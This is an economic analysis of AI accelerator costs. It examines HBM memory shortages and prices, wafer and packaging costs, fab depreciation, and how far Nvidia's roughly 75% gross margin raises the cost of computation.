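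HBM prices reacted later because buyers and manufacturers set them a year at a time. TrendForce forecasts that the average price will rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that is a rise from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte.

Part of the increase comes from a shift toward HBM4, which costs more to produce than HBM3E. But the price of HBM4 itself is rising too. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's projection that the price of a 36 GB stack will rise from about $600 to $1,300.

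The rise makes sense because by June 2026 a wafer of ordinary DRAM brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to 이데일리's *HBM보다 수익성 높은 범용D램…내년 HBM 몸값 더 뛴다* (2026). Memory makers therefore had little reason to expand HBM production unless its price went up. AI companies can't easily avoid the increase. Epoch estimates that the four big American chip designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about a tenth of its advanced logic capacity. They could therefore outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but mostly had to compete with one another for HBM.

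Nvidia's Rubin generation is the most exposed to rising memory prices because it uses HBM4. Nvidia designed the Rubin GPU for 288 GB, or eight 36 GB stacks, which would cost about $4,800 at the 2026 price and $10,400 at the price projected for 2027. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference that SK hynix had agreed to charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40. This is hearsay, but the prices are within TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027, which works out at $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At $32, Rubin's memory would cost $9,200, well above the manufacturing cost of an entire B200.

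An extra $5,000 for each of a data center's 500,000 GPUs adds $2.5 billion up front and raises the yearly cost of computation by about 7%. The actual increase for Rubin would be smaller, because its GPUs draw more power and fewer can run on a gigawatt. But servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM and flash storage, which have become more expensive too.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory's overall share much higher, with DRAM and flash making up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because it would leave only 32% for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In Epoch's model, the facility alone takes 37% of the upfront cost.

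SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026 and expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and existing contracts and current negotiations cover nearly all its output through 2029. SK hynix benefits if customers expect a long shortage, so its signed contracts are better evidence than its forecasts.

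### Getting by with less HBM

Chip designers have started to economize on memory. In August 2026 Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more HBM4 stacks with eight layers instead of twelve (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). With eight layers, the same number of memory dies makes 50% more stacks. Cantor's contacts said Nvidia wanted to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs despite the memory shortage.

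An eight-layer stack holds a third less data than a twelve-layer one but still needs a base die, so its cost falls by less than a third. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects it to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte. A GPU with eight such stacks would have 192 GB instead of 288 GB, and its memory would cost 20–27% less.

The change hardly affects the chip's rated speed, because the logic dies stay the same and each HBM4 stack connects to the processor through 2,048 data lines regardless of its number of layers. FLOP per dollar therefore goes up, but useful work per dollar may not. The memory has to hold the model and a running record of every conversation in progress. With less memory, a chip can serve fewer users at a time, or the operator has to spread the model over more chips. A model that needs 1,152 GB fits on four GPUs with 288 GB each but takes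 six with 192 GB. The six cost more than the four because each gigabyte is more expensive and the operator also has to buy two more sets of logic dies and packaging.

Denser memory dies could make up for much of the loss. If each layer held 4 GB instead of 3 GB, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 GB, almost as much as the 36 GB in today's twelve-layer stack.

Nvidia has also accepted slower memory. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the bandwidth it requires of HBM4 for its Vera Rubin systems by 13% so that more of the manufacturers' output would qualify. A model produces text one piece at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it generates text. In the worst case, a 13% cut would make generation 13% slower.

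Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would greatly reduce memory bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM3E die takes 32 DDR5 dies, and fitting enough of them close to the processor is impractical. Ordinary DRAM therefore works well only for data that the chip seldom reads. Groq and Cerebras make accelerators that instead keep data in SRAM, which is memory on the logic die itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but it takes up so much silicon per gigabyte that a large model needs many chips. SRAM would become more attractive if logic silicon got much cheaper while HBM stayed expensive.

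### Which of these costs could fall

The cost of packaging failures is the easiest to reduce, because failures become less common as manufacturers gain experience with a design. So far, each new generation has reversed part of that improvement by using a larger package, which is harder to handle and fails more often. If designs changed less after an efficiency plateau, packaging yields near 95% could become normal and stay there.

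The price of packaging could probably fall somewhat too. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025, and the four big designers went from using 99% of capacity early in the year to about 84% at the end. The shortage eased within a year, but Hart reports that customers have since reserved all capacity until at least mid-2027.

HBM is harder to judge, because its price combines a lasting cost with a temporary one. The costs of the extra wafer area, the stacking and the base die will remain because they are part of the design. Scarcity almost certainly caused the jump from $600 to $1,300 for one stack, since HBM4 was getting easier to make at the time. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that its HBM4 yields had exceeded its plans (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*).

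New factories should eventually bring memory prices down, but perhaps not quickly. SK hynix argues that new factories add less supply than they used to, because advanced memory takes more processing and memory cells have become difficult to shrink (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company also plans to put up buildings early but install equipment only as demand requires, which would make the gluts that lowered memory prices in the past less likely. TrendForce is a little more optimistic about ordinary DRAM. It expects quarterly price increases to shrink to between 0% and 5% in the second half of 2027, which would slow or stop the rise in prices but not reverse it.

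If HBM eventually sold for half of Epoch's $15 per gigabyte and packaging yields reached 95%, a B200 would cost about $4,100 to make, 36% less than Epoch's estimate. Computation would be about 3% cheaper if the chip's price fell by the same dollar amount. With HBM at $32 per gigabyte and unchanged yields, the same chip would cost about $10,500 to make. Future savings measured from 2027 prices will therefore be much larger, but a good part of them would come only from the shortage ending.

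## Can the cost of a given area of silicon fall?

Chip designers buy silicon by the wafer, so the cost of a die depends on the price of the wafer, the number of dies that fit on it and the share that work. Wafers from older manufacturing processes have become much cheaper, and today's advanced wafers could too after chips stop becoming more energy efficient. AI companies would save little, though, because logic dies account for only about a seventh of the cost of making an Nvidia B200.

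### From a wafer to a working die

A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 707 square centimeters. At $17,000 per wafer, silicon made with TSMC's 4NP process costs about $24 per square centimeter.

About 65 dies of 800 mm² fit on the wafer. They cover 74% of it, since rectangles leave gaps along a round edge. At $17,000 per wafer, each die costs about $260, but not every die works. Epoch AI treats 60% as the most likely yield, which leaves 39 good dies at about $435 each. The two dies in a B200 therefore cost roughly $900.

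Many dies fail because of tiny defects, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire. If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *A* is the die's area in square centimeters, *D* is the average number of defects per square centimeter, and *e* is about 2.718. A 60% yield on 8 cm² dies implies about 0.064 defects per square centimeter, or about one per 16 cm². Yield falls exponentially with area, so a die twice as large would have a yield of 60% × 60% = 36%.

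Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described this tradeoff in 1965. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper until falling yields outweighed the savings. At the time, that point was about 50 components per chip, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated.

The next table shows what the B200's 1,600 mm² of logic would cost if one thing changed at a time.

| Change | Yield | Cost of the logic dies |
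|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $870 |
| Half as many defects | 77% | $680 |
| Nvidia uses half of the faulty dies | 80% usable | $650 |
| Four 400 mm² dies instead of two large ones | 77% | $610 |
| No defects | 100% | $520 |

Using four smaller dies could save $260, partly by wasting less of the wafer's edge, but the dies would need extra circuits to communicate, and the package would need more connections. Packaging and failed packages already cost about $2,100 per B200, so a more complicated package could easily cancel the saving.

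Manufacturers can use faulty dies because an accelerator has many identical blocks and can run with a few switched off. The H100's design has 144 processor blocks, for example, but the fastest version Nvidia sells has 132 active. If Epoch's yield range already counts dies with faulty blocks as good, much of this saving has already happened.

A perfect yield would save only about $350, or 5% of the B200's manufacturing cost. Larger savings on logic would have to come from cheaper wafers.

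### What wafers cost now

So far, wafers have become more expensive with each new node, or generation of manufacturing technology.

| Process | Reported price per wafer | Price per cm² | Two 800 mm² dies at 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4NP | $17,000 | $24 | $870 |
| 3 nm | $20,000–27,000 | $28–38 | $1,030–1,380 |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | $42 | $1,540 |
| 1.4 nm (planned) | up to $45,000 | $64 | $2,310 |

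TSMC keeps its prices private, and press reports disagree. The low figure for 3 nm comes from TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). The high figure comes from TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025), which puts the price of 2 nm wafers 10–20% above that of 3 nm wafers. The same premium over TrendForce's 3 nm price would put 2 nm wafers at only $22,000–24,000. The price for 1.4 nm is a forecast in TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025).

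The $17,000 wafer price for 4NP, a refined version of TSMC's 5 nm process, is also uncertain. It is almost the same as the $16,988 that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated for 5 nm wafers in 2020, in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. Jones's *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) argues that CSET's figure is too high. Jones sells a competing cost model, but checks it against TSMC's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a 2 nm wafer at more than $30,000, about twice the price of a 5 nm one, which implies roughly $15,000 for 5 nm. An error of $2,000 in the wafer price would change the cost of a B200 by only about $100.

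Prices are rising within each node too. Chip designers have received notices of increases of 10% to more than 20% for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a smaller base increase of 5–10% for advanced nodes. Customers who want more high-performance chips than they ordered would pay another 10–15%, so scarcity accounts for part of the higher price. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) attributes the increase to rising costs, from more expensive materials and equipment and from TSMC's new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany.

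### Why each node has cost more

Making a wafer at a newer node takes more steps and more expensive machines. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. EUV prints up to 14 layers on a 5 nm wafer, and each EUV machine cost about $120 million in 2020. The newest type costs about $500 million before tariffs, according to Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider*.

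Chip factories, or fabs, have become more expensive along with their machines. Rock's law is the claim that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. Several fabs built in 1998 cost roughly $1.5 billion each, and a 2018 estimate put the cost of TSMC's 3 nm fab at $19.45 billion. EmbeddedRelated calculates that this is growth of 13.7% a year, or a doubling about every five and a half years.

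Fab costs have not grown steadily. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on fab economics, quotes a 2003 article by Ross, who pointed out that fabs still cost about $2 billion each when Rock's law implied $10 billion. Ross also argued that a fab's price matters less than the value of what it makes. Between the early 1990s and 2003, throughput rose from 20 wafers an hour to 40 or 50.

The same is true of newer fabs in CSET's model. The investment needed for each wafer of yearly capacity rose by about half over three node changes, from $11,220 at 16 nm to $16,746 at 5 nm. The total cost of a fab has grown much faster, partly because new fabs produce more wafers.

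Chipmakers used to offset rising costs by switching to larger wafers, which lowered the cost of processing each square centimeter. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) dates the last such switch, to 300 mm, to around 2002. The industry expected 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node, but they never arrived. A 450 mm wafer would have 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer and hold about 163 B200 dies, 2.5 times as many. If designs stopped changing, chipmakers might have more time to recover the cost of such a switch, but they would first have to change every machine in the fab.

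### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

An expensive wafer can still be a bargain if it holds enough transistors, the tiny switches that make up a logic circuit. Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, writes the relationship as:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

For decades, the cost of a given area of silicon hardly rose, while each new process node halved the area per transistor. A new node arrived every two to three years, so the cost per transistor fell by 20–30% a year.

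Intel's figures show that its cost per transistor kept falling even as wafers became more expensive. Between the 130 nm node in 2002 and the 14 nm node in 2014, its processing cost per area rose by a factor of 2.5, but the area per transistor shrank to about 4% of its starting value. The cost per transistor therefore fell by roughly 17% a year, to 11% of its starting value. Intel prepared these figures for investors, and Flamm suspects that they partly reflect a trend line instead of measured averages, because the reported area shrinks by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row.

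Companies that buy wafers from foundries such as TSMC, which make chips for outside customers, saw less improvement. Around the 20 nm node, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node for their graphics chips.

Flamm looked for the slowdown in official price indexes. American producer prices for microprocessors fell almost 50% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but only about 3% a year in the mid-2010s. Korean export prices for DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. A quality-adjusted index of foundry wafer prices was already falling more slowly before it ended in 2010.

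Prices are imperfect evidence about costs because they include profit. By 2011 three companies sold 80–90% of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition might explain some of the slowdown. But the slowdown appeared in several products at about the same time, which makes a common technical cause likely.

More recent estimates are mixed. A table in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, shows the cost per transistor falling by 16% from 7 nm to 5 nm but only 4% from 5 nm to 3 nm. However, multiplying the table's wafer prices by its circuit areas gives a fall of about 20% for the step to 3 nm. The results may differ because memory cells and wiring shrink less than logic does. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions a more pessimistic analysis that found no decrease in more than a decade.

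If transistors barely get cheaper, buyers move to new nodes mainly for speed and energy efficiency. *Defying Moore* argues for well-designed AI chips on 12 nm wafers, which cost less than half as much as 5 nm ones. But by its own figures, a circuit uses 43% as much power at 5 nm as at 12 nm. If the older technology raised only the power used by GPUs, which is about 40% of a data center's total, power-related costs would rise by around $1.4 million per megawatt a year. All the logic dies for that megawatt cost about $0.1 million a year, so using 12 nm chips would cost more overall even if their dies were free.

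Once chips stop becoming more energy efficient, energy savings will no longer be a reason to buy expensive wafers. Designers would then switch to a new node only if cheaper or faster transistors justified its price. Wafer prices would at least stop rising from node to node.

### When the machines are paid for

Equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of processing a wafer, according to TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025). The rest goes to blank wafers, chemicals, gases, electricity, water, the building and everything else. Labor makes up less than 2%, so cheaper labor can hardly lower the cost. TechInsights estimates that a wafer would cost less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan if both came from new, identical fabs.

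Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over several years in a company's accounts. Jones says TSMC depreciates equipment over five years and buildings over ten. In the sixth year the equipment charge drops to zero, and the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. The fab still has to pay for materials, power, staff and maintenance. If TechInsights includes maintenance in equipment's two-thirds share of the cost, that probably explains why the cost doesn't fall by the full two-thirds.

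Hutcheson cites TechInsights' model, in which a wafer from TSMC's new Arizona fab costs more than twice as much to make as one from Fab 18 in Taiwan. If both fabs were new, the gap would be under 10%, so nearly all of it comes from Fab 18's advantages as an older fab, including equipment that TSMC has largely written off. Hutcheson calls it one of the industry's oldest rules that a new fab should never compete against a depreciated one.

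The end of depreciation only means that the owner has finished recording an expense from years earlier. A lasting saving comes from using each machine for longer. CSET estimates that a 5 nm fab requires an investment of $16,746 for each wafer it can make per year. If investors want a 10% annual return, the owner has to earn about $4,400 per wafer to cover that investment over five years, but only $2,200 if the fab lasts 15 years. The saving of $2,200 is 13% of the wafer's price, before any extra maintenance.

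Customers may not get all of that saving. According to Jones, foundries usually keep part of the gain when equipment is paid off, so their profit margins are higher on old nodes than on new ones. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specializes in older nodes, told investors in 2024 that lower depreciation would bring its gross margin back to 40%, which means it expected to keep much of the saving (Taipei Times, 2024).

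### What happened to prices at older nodes

The 28 nm node, introduced in 2011, is a good test because foundries still use it heavily. DiskMFR's vendor blog post *1.4nm Wafer Costs Unveiled* gives a price of about $5,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2013. According to a post in the online forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the Chinese foundry SMIC later cut its price from $2,500 to $1,500. The sources are weak and cover different companies, but they imply that the price halved in about a decade and then fell further in a price war.

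There is better evidence for the price war itself. Demand for older nodes surged during the pandemic, then fell while Chinese foundries kept adding capacity. TrendForce's *SMIC, Hua Hong Reportedly Pressure Taiwan Foundries with up to 40% Discount* (2024) reports that Chinese foundries offered 300 mm wafers at up to 40% below Taiwanese foundries' prices, the same percentage as a cut from $2,500 to $1,500.

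Company accounts are a more reliable source for average prices. UMC had revenue of NT$74.24 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped the equivalent of 1.212 million 300 mm wafers, according to 黃 (2026), in *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產*. That is about $1,900 per wafer, or $2.70 per square centimeter, at the exchange rate in UMC's first-quarter results (SemiWiki, *Business traction on 22nm continues to gain momentum*, 2026). UMC's gross margin was 34%, so each wafer cost about $1,300 to make.

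GlobalFoundries (2025), another foundry without the most advanced nodes, shipped 602,000 wafers in the third quarter of 2025 and had revenue of $1.688 billion, or about $2,800 per wafer.

A 4NP wafer costs six to nine times as much as these, but it is unlikely to become as cheap, because older nodes need fewer steps and no EUV machines, and both companies' averages include nodes much older than 28 nm. The change in the price of 28 nm wafers over time is a better guide to how far the price of a 4NP wafer could fall.

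Prices at older nodes have also started rising again. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* links SMIC's increase to demand for memory. TSMC will charge more for older nodes from January 2027, partly because it has moved capacity to advanced ones, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). UMC used 79% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026 and 92% in the third. It expects its average price to rise by about 10% in 2027, partly because of a better product mix, according to *開成法會了？* (黃, 2026). TechSpot reports that TrendForce expects the steepest increases for 200 mm wafers, which generally come from the oldest fabs.

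This makes sense if paid-off equipment lowers the minimum price a foundry can accept but doesn't determine what it charges. A foundry with idle machines gains from any order that covers its materials, power and labor. When its fabs are full, customers bid against each other, and the price can rise until it covers the cost of a new fab. UMC is now adding capacity, and its finance chief expects depreciation to keep rising. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's gross margin was 34%, still well short of the 40% it had hoped for.

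The price of TSMC's last advanced node might fall less than the price of 28 nm did. Makers of phones and AI chips left 28 nm for newer nodes, which freed up capacity, but after a plateau they might have no better node to move to. If demand for computation kept growing, foundries would also need new fabs, and prices would have to cover their cost. But competitors would push prices down, because they could catch up with TSMC more easily once it stopped advancing.

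### How much cheaper wafers would save

If the price of a 4NP wafer halved, as the price of 28 nm wafers seems to have done in about a decade, a B200's logic dies would cost about $435 less. Including dies lost in failed packages, the saving would be closer to $550, or 9% of the chip's manufacturing cost. If Nvidia lowered its price by the same dollar amount, the total cost of computation would fall by less than 1%. Even free logic dies would lower it by only about 1.6%.

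Memory is also made from wafers, and it accounts for much more of a B200's cost than logic does. DRAM makers, too, depend on expensive machines that keep working after they are paid off. If wafer processing accounted for half of the $2,900 that Nvidia pays for a B200's HBM, halving the processing cost would save about $725 per chip, or $920 including memory lost in failed packages. If logic also became cheaper, the B200 would cost 23% less to make and computation would be about 2% cheaper.

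Memory makers can also lower the cost of each bit without shrinking features. According to Flamm, flash memory makers found it cheaper to stack cells vertically with existing manufacturing technology than to move to a smaller node. Korean export prices for flash fell by about 13% a year from 2011 to 2016, while DRAM prices stopped falling. DRAM makers have not yet managed to stack cells this way in volume production. HBM stacks separate dies, each of which still needs its own area on a wafer.

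During the current shortage, making memory wafers cheaper to produce would probably raise manufacturers' profits before it lowered prices. SK hynix has an operating margin of 80%, so its costs are only a fifth of its revenue.

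## How much of the price is profit, and would it shrink?

Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. This markup accounts for about a third of the cost of an AI data center, so reducing it could save much more than reducing any manufacturing cost. Without the markup, computation would be about 1.5 times cheaper. It probably won't disappear, but a plateau in energy efficiency would weaken several of the reasons Nvidia can charge so much.

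### From cost to price

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it. If the margin is *m*, then:

price = cost ÷ (1 − *m*)

The price is twice the cost at a margin of 50%, four times at 75%, and five times at 80%. When margins are high, a small change in the margin makes a big difference to the price.

Gross margin overstates profit because it doesn't subtract the cost of research, sales staff and administration. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, which implies direct costs of about $29 billion. Operating expenses, including research, were another $9.2 billion. The remaining $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, was operating profit.

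Earlier estimates that cheaper memory or silicon would lower the cost of computation by a few percent assumed that Nvidia would cut its price by only the amount it saved. If it kept the same percentage margin instead, each dollar saved in manufacturing would lower the price by four dollars.

The same arithmetic applies when costs rise, as they are now. Nvidia had forecast that memory prices would reduce its gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter after October, according to Webull. At 71.5%, direct costs take $28.50 of every $100 of sales, up from $25 at a 75% margin. Raising a $100 price by $3.50 would restore Nvidia's profit in dollars, but restoring the 75% margin would take an increase of $14. Nvidia plans to raise prices in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027, and the size of the increase will show whether it aims to restore its dollar profit or its margin.

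### Why the B200 earns more than Nvidia as a whole

The B200 costs about $6,400 to make and reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, a gross margin of 79% to 84%. Nvidia's overall margin is lower. Epoch AI's explanation is that Nvidia sells most of its chips in servers and racks with other parts, which probably have lower margins.

A few of those parts are enough to close the gap. If Nvidia sells a B200 for $35,000 at an 82% margin and adds $3,100 of other components at cost, the margin on the bundle is 75%.

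Nvidia's other businesses explain much less. Its gaming products had a gross margin of 58% in the July quarter, according to S&P Global (2026), but data centers brought in 93% of revenue in the October quarter. If everything else earned the gaming margin, the data center business would have a margin of about 76%, one percentage point above the company's overall margin.

NVIDIA's company-wide margin changed little between the July quarter of 2025, when it was 72.4%, and a year later, when it was 75.0%, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Margins on single products have been higher. Patel and colleagues put the H100's margin at more than 85% in March 2024, which would mean a price of almost seven times cost.

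### Margins on top of margins

Nvidia's direct costs include its suppliers' profits, and those are also high.

| Company | Margin in its latest quarter | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 74.8% gross | 4.0 |
| TSMC | 66.4% gross | 3.0 |
| SK hynix | 80% operating | 5.0 |
| UMC (older chips) | 34% gross | 1.5 |

TSMC's figure comes from 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. SK hynix's figure is an operating margin, which already subtracts research and overheads, so its gross margin must be even higher.

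Markups multiply as a part moves along the supply chain. Nvidia pays about $900 for a B200's logic dies, which cost TSMC about $300 to produce if it earns its average margin on them. If Nvidia charges four times what it paid, the buyer pays $3,600, or 12 times TSMC's cost. For memory, at SK hynix's current margin, the buyer would pay 20 times the production cost.

Without TSMC's margin on the logic and packaging and SK hynix's margin on the memory, Nvidia's manufacturing cost for a B200 would fall from $6,400 to roughly $3,200. This uses SK hynix's margin from a year ago (about 47%) because Epoch's prices date from before the shortage. Both margins are company averages, so the result is rough. Computation would be 4–5% cheaper if Nvidia passed on the saving dollar for dollar, and about 18% cheaper if it kept its own margin at 75%.

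Companies further down the chain keep less profit. Those that assemble AI servers, such as Foxconn and Supermicro, have usually had gross margins of around 10% or lower, which adds at most about a ninth to their costs. They buy the expensive parts from Nvidia, and customers can easily switch from one assembler to another.

Only companies that rent their chips pay a cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch's 2023 study assumed a margin of 40%, which would make the rent about 1.7 times the provider's cost. Epoch's yearly cost of $8.5 million per megawatt is for a company that runs its models in its own data centers, so it includes no cloud provider's profit.

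### Is there a fourfold gain to come?

Forecaster Romeo Dean expects "a 4x one-time gain from Nvidia's margin gradually going down". Spread over 20 years, that gain would add about 7% a year to the growth in FLOP per dollar. Dean forecasts total growth of about 40% a year until 2045, provided that nobody builds AI with general human-level abilities before then. Most of it comes from getting more FLOP/s out of each square millimeter of silicon, which Dean expects to improve by about 25% a year. Cheaper manufacturing adds another 5%.

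A commenter in the same thread objected that Nvidia's margin is only about 25% of the cost of a data center. The commenter used figures from SemiAnalysis, which put Nvidia's products at $22 billion per gigawatt, out of $34 billion for all computing equipment and about $50 billion including the building.

The objection is right in substance, but 25% is too low for the margin's share of the data center's cost. At a 75% margin, $22 billion of Nvidia products includes $16.5 billion of margin, which is 33% of the $50 billion total. The share would be 25% only if the margin were about 57%. However, 25% is a plausible estimate of the saving, since the margin won't fall to zero, as the reply also pointed out. If the margin fell to 42%, the data center would cost $12.5 billion less, or 25%.

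Epoch's model gives a similar share. If Nvidia's products make up the same fraction of computing equipment as in SemiAnalysis's figures, they cost about $15.5 billion of the $38 billion total, and Nvidia's margin is 31% of the total. If we instead multiply the B200's margin of $28,600 per chip by 500,000 chips, Nvidia's margin is $14.3 billion, or 38% of the total. A third is a reasonable middle figure.

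The price of Nvidia's products would fall by Dean's factor of four only if the margin fell from 75% to zero. The next table shows how much a smaller fall in the margin would reduce that price and the total cost of computation in Epoch's model.

| Nvidia's gross margin | Its products are cheaper by a factor of | Total per megawatt a year | Computation is cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (today) | 1.0 | $8.5 million | 1.0 |
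| 60% | 1.6 | $7.1 million | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $6.6 million | 1.3 |
| 34% (UMC's margin) | 2.6 | $6.2 million | 1.4 |
| 24% (no operating profit) | 3.0 | $6.0 million | 1.4 |
| 0% | 4.0 | $5.7 million | 1.5 |

At its current sales volume and operating expenses, Nvidia would break even at a gross margin of 24%. It could accept a lower margin without losing money only if it spent less on research and other overheads or sold more. Eliminating Nvidia's profit would therefore make computation only about 1.4 times cheaper, not four times. Spread over 20 years, that is less than 2% a year.

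Cutting the profit margin from 75% to 50% saves $1.9 million per megawatt a year, while cutting it from 50% to zero saves only another $0.9 million.

### What an efficiency lead is worth

Nvidia's chips have often done more work per watt than competing chips. Because efficiency lowers every part of a data center's cost, buyers will pay far more for it than they save on electricity.

In Epoch's model, Nvidia's products account for about $3.7 million of the yearly $8.5 million per megawatt, and everything else for $4.8 million. Suppose a site with a rival's accelerators does 20% fewer operations per megawatt. To match the Nvidia site's cost per operation, it can cost only 80% as much, or $6.8 million. Everything else still costs $4.8 million, which leaves $2.0 million for accelerators, so the rival has to charge at least 46% less than Nvidia.

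If the site were a third less efficient, the rival could charge only about $0.9 million, roughly what Nvidia's own products cost to make. If it were 44% less efficient, the rival's accelerators would be a bad deal even if they were free.

This explains much of Nvidia's pricing. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Nvidia had "supreme pricing power" and pointed to its advantage in performance and total cost of ownership over AMD's and Intel's chips and those that hyperscalers design for themselves, except Google's TPU.

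A plateau would weaken this advantage more than any of Nvidia's others. Rivals now have to catch up with a company that releases better chips every year. If Nvidia's chips stopped becoming more efficient, rivals could match them a few years later, and Nvidia could no longer charge extra for efficiency. The exception would be if something, such as patents or secret design methods, kept rivals from reaching the same plateau.

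### Software, supply and shortage

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that the systems, software and supply chain around Nvidia's chips have always protected it from competitors, rather than the chips themselves. Hyperscalers brought its newest platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous one took. A rival with an equally good chip would still need to match that speed.

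Software keeps customers with Nvidia because moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting code. But rewriting is mostly a one-time cost, while a cheaper chip saves money on every purchase. A company that spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia hardware could save $5 billion a year by switching to a rival at half the price, which would pay for a lot of programmers. Today the new code may need major changes when the next chip arrives. If chip designs were stable, the code would stay useful for longer, so Nvidia's software advantage would probably shrink, though more slowly among small customers, who have less to gain from switching.

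Nvidia has also reserved a lot of supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, according to Manufacturing Dive, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts them at $390 billion in November. That would cover more than three years of Nvidia's direct costs at the October quarter's rate. Kerravala reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

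While memory and packaging are scarce, such agreements leave less for competitors. They would be much less useful in a market with spare capacity. If demand fell short, Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts, and would have good reason to cut prices to sell what it made from them.

The simplest reason for high margins is that Nvidia can't make enough chips. Webull reports that Nvidia expected demand to grow by about 100% in the following year but supply to limit its revenue growth to about 70%, a forecast it has since raised to about 75%. A company that has sold everything it can make would only earn less by cutting its price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects the shortage to last at least until early 2028.

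It is unclear how a plateau would affect the shortage. Demand would fall because owners would have less reason to replace working chips with new ones that are no more efficient. But every increase in computation would need proportionally more chips and power. I think the growth of spending matters more than the plateau itself. Dean's reasoning also suggests this, since it implies that Nvidia's margins should fall sharply once investment in AI stops growing so fast.

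### When the profit moves to someone else

Competition between chip designers lowers the price of computation only if they can make more chips. Suppose Nvidia lost all its advantages, but memory makers couldn't increase their output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Buyers would compete for the same number of chips as before, so the price would stay about the same. The designers would bid up the price of memory until their own profits were gone.

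If a B200 sells for $35,000, its HBM could cost roughly nine times Epoch's estimate before the chip's manufacturing cost exceeded its price. This is an extreme case, since high prices would encourage memory makers to build new factories, but it shows how much profit the owner of a scarce part could capture.

Nvidia forecast a lower margin because of higher memory prices, while the operating margin of the memory maker SK hynix rose from about 47% to 80% in a year. Nvidia's customers will pay at least part of the higher memory cost once Nvidia's own price increases take effect.

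TSMC might keep more of its margin than Nvidia does, because every major designer of AI chips depends on it. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 as it shipped more 2 nm chips. New processes usually have lower margins at first, so if TSMC stopped introducing them, its overall margin could rise until competitors caught up. If that margin eventually fell to UMC's 34%, TSMC's prices would halve even if its costs stayed the same.

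The scarce input might be grid connections rather than chips. The owners of suitable sites could then charge more while accelerators became cheap.

### Memory in a glut and a boom

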